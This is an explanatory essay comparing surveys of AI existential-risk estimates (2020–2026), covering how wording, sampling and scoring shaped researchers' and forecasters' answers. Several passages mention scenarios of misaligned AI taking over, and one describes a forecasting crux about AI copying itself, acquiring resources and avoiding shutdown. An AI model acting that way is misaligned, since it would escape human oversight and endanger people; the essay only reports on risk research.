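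### Two surveys of AI risk researchers

The earliest survey is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020 the three researchers sent it to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, at organisations including MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and 75 answered. Respondents estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe "due to AI", however far in the future, by choosing the closest number from a list. The mean estimate was 23% and the median 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%.

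A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. That included an AI takeover, but also a war between humans that wouldn't have happened without AI. A LessWrong reader objected that the definition combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little. One of the researchers agreed, and said the instructions should have made this clear.

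They also asked what the risk would be if people sympathetic to effective altruism, rationality or longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 32%. Respondents seem to have expected this work to prevent a good deal of the danger, so someone who lost confidence in that work could raise their p(doom) a lot without changing their mind about AI itself.

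Most of the survey concerned the form a catastrophe would take. Respondents assumed that AI had caused one and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals and people lose some or all of their influence over the future. One of these was the older scenario of a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. 69% of respondents said they thought this scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Many specialists had therefore moved away from it by 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Carlier and colleagues warned that some of them might only have come to expect a different catastrophe to happen first. The answers also depend on people remembering what they used to think.

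Nine months later, in May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran a much shorter survey, published as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). He sent it to about 117 people: MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and those working on long-term AI topics at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He received 44 answers. In two questions, he asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, first because humanity does too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

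The mean estimate of existential risk from too little research was about 30% and the median 20%. For risk from AI systems that don't do what people intended, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%.

Many respondents told Bensinger that their numbers were unstable, and several weren't sure what he was asking. One answered 20% to both questions as a compromise. They would have given a higher number if "drastically less" included a wonderful future that could have been far better, and a lower one if it meant only destroying the world or something equally terrible. Another gave a 50% chance of AI systems not doing what people intended, but thought their answer would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading.

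In 2017 Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his survey question about research. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also became less sure that his guess had been right. He hadn't surveyed anyone in 2017, so he couldn't tell how much of the difference was a change of opinion.

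### Why the researchers' answers differed

The two surveys went to overlapping groups of people, and no company released anything like ChatGPT in the nine months between them. Yet the median was 10% in the first and 30% for the closest question in the second. The increase is more surprising because the 2020 survey used a broader definition, which included wars and deliberate misuse that Bensinger's question mostly left out. If about half of the 10% came from AI pursuing the wrong goals, as the scenario answers suggest, the figure comparable to his 30% is closer to 5%.

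The result surprised people who knew the field well. Five of the six forum members who published forecasts of Bensinger's medians guessed too low on the question about research. Clarke, who had helped run the earlier survey, forecast 5% for both questions.

Chance is probably not the main reason for the 17-point gap between the two surveys' means. If the answers in both surveys were as spread out as those to LessWrong's catastrophe question, two random samples of this size would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries.

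MIRI researchers, who are unusually pessimistic, account for part of the gap. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of the 43 who did so in the earlier survey. Their answers to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended averaged 80%. Without them, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%, still above the earlier survey's 23%. The sample may have included more MIRI staff, because the people who didn't name an employer also gave high answers, averaging 45%.

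The 2020 survey's mailing list also left out OpenAI and DeepMind and included several groups that didn't work mainly on AGI. Adding OpenAI doesn't explain Bensinger's higher result, because respondents who named it as their employer gave a mean of only 21%. Including people who worked mainly on other subjects might explain the lower 2020 result, if they were less worried.

The format of the answers may have mattered more. Bensinger let respondents type any probability, while Carlier and colleagues gave theirs a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought that so many small numbers would make a low answer seem normal, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%. Nobody tested both formats on the same researchers, but format can greatly affect such estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's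 "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 750,000 times lower when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events.

The surveys were also worded differently. One of the researchers behind the 2020 survey thought that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases meant roughly the same thing. Some respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, because people often skip the definitions. Recipients of the 2021 survey could see that it came from someone at MIRI, which may have attracted more worried respondents or raised people's estimates.

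These explanations can all be true, but only the effect of the five MIRI respondents can be quantified. Together, these factors moved the median by 20 points, and no new AI system contributed to the change.

### Forum readers in October 2022

A third survey took place weeks before ChatGPT's release. An EA Forum member who was writing two essays about uncertainty in AI risk forecasts asked forum readers to fill it in, and 42 did. Of the 37 who let him publish their answers, 62% had found the survey through Astral Codex Ten, 22% through the EA Forum and 16% through LessWrong. Four called themselves experts and another seven marginally expert.

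On average, respondents gave a 42% chance of an AI catastrophe if somebody invents advanced AI. The average among the experts and near-experts was 52%. The survey's organiser didn't ask when people expected the catastrophe. The forecasts in Eli Lifland's poll the month before were also conditional. The average risk in LessWrong's census a few months later was similar (about 41%), but that estimate wasn't conditional on the invention of advanced AI.

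He also asked the same people for the probability of each step in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument, which runs from the invention of powerful AI to the permanent loss of human control. Multiplying these probabilities gave a risk of 22%, about half the direct estimate. For the experts it was 29%.

People often give a different answer when they estimate a process one step at a time, and some respondents may have feared catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's steps. The method of averaging also matters, because the ordinary mean gives a lot of weight to the most worried people. If one person says 5% and another says 80%, their ordinary mean is 42.5%, but their geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 20%. When the organiser took the geometric mean of the direct estimates instead, the result was much closer to 22%.

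This survey is a weak baseline despite its good timing, because it had 42 volunteers, mostly from a single blog, and its two answers differ by a factor of two. A typical Reddit poll, such as one on r/singularity or r/slatestarcodex, would be even harder to use because it shows only vote totals, not who voted or how they understood the question.

### Surveys that measured priorities

After ChatGPT's release, several surveys covered AI risk without asking how likely a catastrophe was. In August 2023, before a meeting of people who run or fund effective altruist organisations, 41 of 45 invitees answered a survey about the movement's future. On average, they wanted 47% of its resources to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. This share can't be read as a p(doom), because a person could want to spend half the resources on a 5% risk that threatens everyone, or very little on a 50% risk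 that they think nothing will reduce.

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. To attract more responses, AE Studio promised in *Survey for alignment researchers!* to donate to alignment organisations, and these donations came to about $10,000 by 9 March. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about AI on a five-point scale, so their answers can't be converted into a p(doom).

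*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that most of the alignment researchers didn't positively expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did. The effective altruists also misjudged their peers. On average, they rated how promising AI risk was as a cause at 3.84 out of 5, but predicted that the rest of the movement would rate it at 4.43. This could affect p(doom) estimates because many forum members adjust their own towards what they think well-informed people believe. If they overestimate how worried others are, they will adjust too far.

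The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has larger samples and goes back further. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports that respondents in the 2024 round rated how much of the effective altruism movement's resources each cause should receive, from little or nothing to top priority. *EA Survey 2024: Cause Prioritization* reports that support for prioritising AI risk has risen steadily since the survey first included it. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI risk and animal welfare gained support.

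Unlike those in the p(doom) surveys above, this measurement was repeated before and after ChatGPT arrived. After 2022, respondents wanted more of the movement's resources to go to AI. They may have thought a catastrophe more likely, but they may also have expected AGI sooner, seen better opportunities to help or started to care more about future generations. A person can devote more effort to a risk while thinking it less likely, as did the EA Forum member who was about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute.

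The surveys disagree even about which causes should take priority. AE Studio's respondents found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk. A member of the EA Survey's team replied that in his data, people who worked for effective altruist organisations ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. He thought part of the disagreement might come from the word "promising", because respondents can call every cause promising but can give most of the money to only one. AE Studio's team thought the difference came mainly from the samples, since they had recruited only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

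### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed people who were about to attend its Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. CEA asked them, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%.

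The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Half of them were between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent's main worry was nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people deliberately handed control to successors who shared many human values. Estimates can differ severalfold depending on which outcome is being estimated. For example, a commenter on the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with an analysis that gave extinction a 25% chance once AI takes over. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads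 to extinction.

The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033, where AGI meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to estimate a higher risk, as the voters in Lifland's poll would have predicted, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The Summit survey also shows that people's spending priorities are a poor guide to how likely they think a risk is. On a scale from −2 (spend much less) to +2 (spend much more), respondents averaged −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI and +0.78 for preventing a takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent dictatorship. Respondents could give misaligned AI a low score and still think it was dangerous. Some may have thought that other dangers were more neglected, and one commenter pointed out that anyone who pictured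 a fixed budget had to cut something.

Critics on the EA Forum objected to calling the respondents the leaders of AI safety. One guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety, and complained that many had read the same influential memos before they answered. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one set of views but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter said that people who think AGI is far away rarely become leaders in AI safety, so the sample probably leans towards short timelines. It probably also leans towards high estimates of risk, since nobody in it gave a figure below 5%.

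CEA doesn't seem to have published an earlier round of the same survey, which would be the natural comparison. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes a meeting of about 160 people, chosen by eight advisers and through recommendations from about 25 others, and includes no estimates of risk. The meeting also took place after ChatGPT's release, so its attendees couldn't have provided a pre-release baseline.

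### Which surveys can be compared

| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 23% | 10% |
| August 2020 | The same 75 | The same, within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A drastically worse future because of too little safety research | 30% | 20% |
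| May 2021 | The same 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 40% | 30% |
| October 2022 | 42 forum readers | Catastrophe, if advanced AI is invented | 42% | Not reported |
| August 2023 | 41 people who run or fund effective altruist organisations | Share of resources for AI risk (no probability) | – | – |
| Early 2024 | About 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers | Agreement with statements (no probability) | – | – |
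| 2024 | EA Survey respondents | Priority of AI risk (no probability) | – | – |
| February 2026 | 59 Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 34% | 25% |

The 30% from 2021 and the 25% from 2026 come from different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried. Bensinger's 2021 question was about AI and had no deadline, while the Summit's 2026 question covered every cause and stopped at 2100. Suppose a person gives a 30% chance to AI systems ruining the future by not doing what people intended, with 8 of those points falling after 2100, and another 3% to extinction or disempowerment from other causes before 2100. That person would answer 30% to Bensinger's question and 25% to the Summit's without having changed their mind.

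The respondents also differed. Bensinger wrote to researchers at a handful of organisations, whereas CEA invited leaders from across the field, including people who work on policy and advocacy. With 44 responses to one survey and 59 to the other, chance could easily produce a five-point difference between the medians.

With the 2020 survey as the baseline, the median rises from 10% to 25%. This is arguably the better match, since both questions covered existential outcomes in general, not only those caused by AI failing to do what people intended. The Summit question's deadline makes the rise more striking, because a risk before 2100 should be smaller than the same risk at any time. But the Summit question also included disasters unrelated to AI, and its respondents didn't choose from a list with many small numbers. The two baselines are 20 points apart, which is more than either is from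 the Summit result.

None of these surveys asked the same question about p(doom) before and after ChatGPT. Only answers from successive rounds of the EA Survey can reasonably be compared over time, and they measure how much people want to spend on the problem. For p(doom) itself, the fair comparisons are between questions that the same people answered on the same occasion. These show how much the wording can change an estimate, from 42% to 22% in the October 2022 survey, even when people's beliefs stay the same.

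## Forecasting sites, expert panels and AI researchers as comparison groups

If LLMs were strong evidence about the danger of AI, people who never read LessWrong should also have reacted to them. Users of forecasting sites, members of expert panels and researchers who publish at AI conferences have all estimated the existential risk from AI. The conference researchers are the most useful comparison, because AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked them nearly the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, the researchers expected human-level AI more than a decade sooner than they had before, but their estimates of the risk barely changed in the first year.

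### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

Metaculus awards points for accurate forecasts, and Manifold runs prediction markets in play money. Both reward people for saying what they believe, provided that somebody eventually settles the question. This incentive fails for questions about human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the reward for predicting it correctly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and the site uses a logarithmic score, a common rule. If they state a probability p, they get log(p) if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. For an ordinary event, their expected score is:

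0.2 × log(p) + 0.8 × log(1 − p)

The expected score is highest when p is 20%, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% does best by reporting it. If the event is extinction, the first term, for the event happening, disappears because nobody would be alive to score the forecast. The remaining term is highest when p is zero, so a forecaster who cares only about points should answer 0%, whatever they believe.

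Markets have a second problem, which is the long wait for payment. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner in every case, so only the opposite contract, which pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, has any value. At 3% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth only about 11 cents in 2026. Even a trader who was sure of survival would refuse to pay 80 cents for that contract, so a price that implied a 20% risk could last for years because no one would have a reason to correct it. The scoring problem lowers forecasts of extinction, while the wait can keep the risk implied by market prices high, and an outsider can't tell which effect is stronger. A community forecast of extinction is therefore best treated as an opinion poll of people who may be good at forecasting other things.

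Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are better than extinction forecasts because most of them will eventually be scored. They still have a small bias if some forecasters expect AGI to be fatal. A forecaster might think AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2060, and that it would kill everyone before the site could settle the question in half of the early cases and a tenth of the late ones. Out of 100 possible futures, the site would award points in 25 of the early ones and 45 of the late ones. To maximise their points, this forecaster should put the chance of early arrival at 36%, not 50%. Forecasters can therefore update their AGI dates in response to new models while leaving their extinction forecasts unchanged, because the site rewards accuracy only on the dates.

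One way around this is to ask about something that people will live to see. In a play-money market opened in 2024, traders forecast the probability that the median AI researcher will give to "extremely bad" outcomes in a later AI Impacts survey. In March 2026 the market's creator decided to settle it with the December 2024 round and extended the deadline until the results came out. Traders can win by predicting what researchers will say, but that may be quite different from the risk.

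### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other. Because forecasts about the distant future can't be scored for decades, the institute also had them predict other participants' answers.

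| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent", which is right for the experts but far too high for the superforecasters.

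Individual estimates varied far more than these medians did. Among the superforecasters and experts together, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Like LessWrong's catastrophe question, the tournament's question did not cover futures in which AI permanently takes control but people survive.

In April and May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, FRI ran a smaller experiment known as an adversarial collaboration. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to work together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

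The collaboration tested whether two months of argument could bring the two groups' estimates together, and they remained about 20 percentage points apart. It didn't measure the effect of ChatGPT, because both groups had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 when they gave their first answers.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides thought this mattered, but the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was about the longer term. When the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low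 wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

Some of the sceptics' very low numbers come from the 2100 deadline, because they expected changes of that size to take much longer. Such a sceptic could end up with a much higher p(doom) if they shortened their timelines.

### Panels on progress and on catastrophe by 2030

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to following opinions over time, because it repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts did on 71% of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, whereas the public's median was 10%. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. These forecasts cover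 AI's capabilities and use, and can't be used to derive a p(doom).

A forecast of opinions can also easily be mistaken for a forecast of events, as happened with one of LEAP's results. LEAP described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one with "rapid" progress, and asked experts what share of panellists would later say that reality most resembled each one. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute restored the original wording after readers on the EA Forum objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

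An answer of 23% can mean two very different things. If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else. They would also all answer 23% if they each thought there was a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. Only in the second case is 23% anything like a probability of rapid progress. Asking about other people's judgments solves the problem of how to reward a forecaster, but it makes the answer harder to interpret.

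MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative did ask a separate panel about catastrophe. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered in three rounds in late 2025. After each round they could read one another's reasoning anonymously and revise their answers. IDM reported that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. With cost-effective countermeasures, they judged five kinds to be above 10%.

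These five-year figures might seem surprisingly high to someone used to p(doom) estimates, but the panel's definition of catastrophe was broader. An event counted if it killed more than a million people, caused losses of over $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a few very expensive cyberattacks would be enough. The panel also began long after ChatGPT's release, so it has no answers from before then to compare.

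### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace has led four AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents have published in major AI conferences and journals, and most have no connection to the forums. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions matched those of the two earlier rounds. The 2022 round took place in the summer, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the next in October 2023.

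In both rounds, respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be possible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast reached 50% at 2060 in the 2022 round and at 2047 in 2023, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported. In the six years between the first two rounds, this date had moved by a single year, from 2061 to 2060. (AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 figure as 2059, and some reports still use that.)

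These forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half the respondents named the year in which HLMI would become 50% likely, and they put it 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years. Even that was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the researchers expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2022, whichever way AI Impacts asked.

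A different group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date is about 70 years later than the 2047 date for HLMI, although the two events seem nearly the same. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the answers to both questions and used a different averaging method, which gave 2073. The 2047 date is therefore a poor guide to when researchers expect human-level AI. The shift towards earlier dates is better supported, because it appears in the answers to both questions.

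The researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, 21 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Most of the change was in how soon respondents thought machines could do everything. A researcher could have been only mildly surprised by what chatbots did in 2023 and still have concluded that machines would reach that point sooner.

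AI Impacts asked about the risk in two ways. In the first, every respondent assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both rounds, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

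If these answers varied about as much as those to the survey's other risk questions, a five-point fall is too large to be chance. A change in who answered might explain it, since AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, though Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect of the expansion on opinion.

The survey also randomly gave each respondent one of several questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One question covered any such outcome caused by future advances in AI. The mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% in both years. Another question covered only the cases in which people fail to control advanced AI. Its mean answer fell from 20.5% to 19.4%, and the median stayed at 10%.

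These two results look stable, but only about 150 people answered each question in 2022. The responses to the first question are consistent with a real change anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. For the second, the change could be anywhere from a fall of over five points to a rise of about three. The researchers could therefore have become slightly more or less worried without the survey detecting it, but their average estimate can't have doubled.

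In 2023, the mean estimate was 19.4% for a disaster caused by losing control of AI, but only 16.2% for a disaster caused by AI in any way. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is just one way for AI to cause a disaster. With such large random groups, this result would rarely happen by chance. Mentioning loss of control probably made a disaster easier to imagine.

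The question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that HLMI will exist and covers more kinds of disaster than the extinction questions, so its answers should be higher, but their mean was only 9%. Different samples can't explain this, because nearly every respondent answered both kinds of question. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reminded people of the other ways things could turn out. Any of 9%, 16% or 19% would be a fair summary of the p(doom) that AI researchers gave in October 2023.

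Some of the change that people often attribute to ChatGPT happened before its release. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. The median didn't reflect this rise, as it was 5% in both years. GPT-3 and a good deal of writing about AI risk came out during this period, and the survey can't separate their effects. In 2023, only one in ten respondents gave a chance of at least 25%, which suggests that the very worried group had shrunk again.

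### The December 2024 round

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people invited by mistake. The table shows the main results, taken from Portfolio, beside those of the two earlier rounds.

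| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for machines doing every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date for machines doing every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| The same question, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points. This can happen because people answer in round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and most of the others say 5% or less, the median is about 5%. If another 2% of respondents then choose 10%, the median jumps to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on which extinction question they got. In 2024, 51% did so across all three versions, so only a small shift in answers was needed to move the median.

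The rise in the mean might be real. If about half of the respondents got this version of the question, as in 2023, chance would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in twenty. A modest change in who answered could also produce it. In a hypothetical case where very worried researchers average 45% and everyone else averages 13%, the overall mean would rise from 16.2% to 18.3% if the worried group grew from 10% to about 16.5% of respondents. Such a shift is possible because the response rate had fallen by a third since the previous round, but nobody has shown that it happened.

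Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, focused more on the spread of estimates. A quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything", so an outsider can't simply defer to it. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The disagreement may then matter less than it seems for government policy, though it matters a lot to somebody using the survey to adjust their own p(doom).

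In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still think first of fake videos or lost jobs.

In 2024, just over half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction from AI, but fewer than half called a powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found that combination hard to accept. He wrote that if he gave extinction a 10% chance, he would call his concern "extreme", and he does. The mismatch may be partly because the question about concern covered the next thirty years, while most of the extinction answers had no deadline. Some researchers may also have typed 10% without finding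 the number alarming, as Carlsmith thinks he once did with 5%.

The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most powerful models, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of three of these companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of the three, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

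These estimates can't make up for the data missing from the survey. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed to take part had something to say, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. But the estimates do show that a few well-placed employees are as worried as many LessWrong members.

### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

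When the 2023 survey results came out, many headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers told a reporter they distrusted the number. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a poll about how much to worry.

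Dietterich makes a good point about the assumption, but it applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes. The extinction questions ask for a probability, so somebody who thought such machines impossible could answer zero. Yet the average answers to those questions were higher. His other complaint, that most respondents probably didn't analyse the risk carefully before giving a number, is harder to answer. The mismatched answers about extinction and loss of control suggest he was right.

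Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it, what the AI could do or when it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond to strangers' requests for extra work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. She also noticed that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

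Other critics thought that AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and other organisations linked to effective altruism might have influenced the questions. Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think existential risk is a real concern. She also said she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

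Grace gave a much fuller defence in *FAQ*, before the fourth survey came out. She wrote that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went on paying respondents, to attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part. She argued that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then deliberately introduce it to satisfy the funders.

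Many critics mentioned the response rate, which was 15% in 2023. In an analysis of 199 surveys that Grace cited, the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, so Grace focused mostly on whether worried researchers were more likely to take part.

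The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. Grace calculated a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the last extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

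She then looked only at researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to answer a survey out of passion for the subject. The median for these researchers was also 5%. Only about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the subject.

AI Impacts also checked who had not answered. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in the journal version of the 2023 results, found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but Grace mentions two exceptions. Women answered about two thirds as often as the average invitee and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates answered 84% as often as average. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction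 risk, so including more of them would have made the results more worrying.

This defends the 5% median convincingly, but the mean less so. So many people answer 5% that the median would stay the same if a large group at either end were removed, but a few high answers can move the mean. If the tenth of respondents with a particular interest in the subject averaged 50%, removing them would lower the 2023 mean for the first extinction question from 16.2% to about 12%. Grace and colleagues did find that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

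Most of these objections matter less for measuring change than for measuring the level of concern. If the questions make respondents sound more worried than they are, they should have done so in both 2022 and 2023, and the difference between the rounds would still be meaningful. The same applies to the question format. In an experiment connected with the XPT, people gave far lower estimates when they saw examples of rare events, but AI Impacts kept the same format in both rounds. A bias that grew or shrank after 2022, however, would distort the comparison. For example, once newspapers had reported "5 percent" as what AI researchers believe, some respondents may have repeated that number in the next survey.

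### Why the dates moved more than the risk

AI Impacts' respondents moved their estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier after ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next round. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar moved by half a percentage point and then by about two. These changes are compatible because the main extinction question has no deadline, so the risk from HLMI counts in full whether it arrives in 2047 or 2060.

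Earlier dates could still raise the answer slightly by making HLMI more likely to arrive at all. In one summary of the 2023 answers, the combined forecast puts the chance of HLMI by 2110 at 80%, so most researchers already expected it eventually. If they had become certain of it, and the risk if HLMI arrives had stayed the same, an estimate for the next century would rise by at most a quarter. The 2023 mean for the extinction question with a 100-year deadline would rise from 14.4% to at most 18%.

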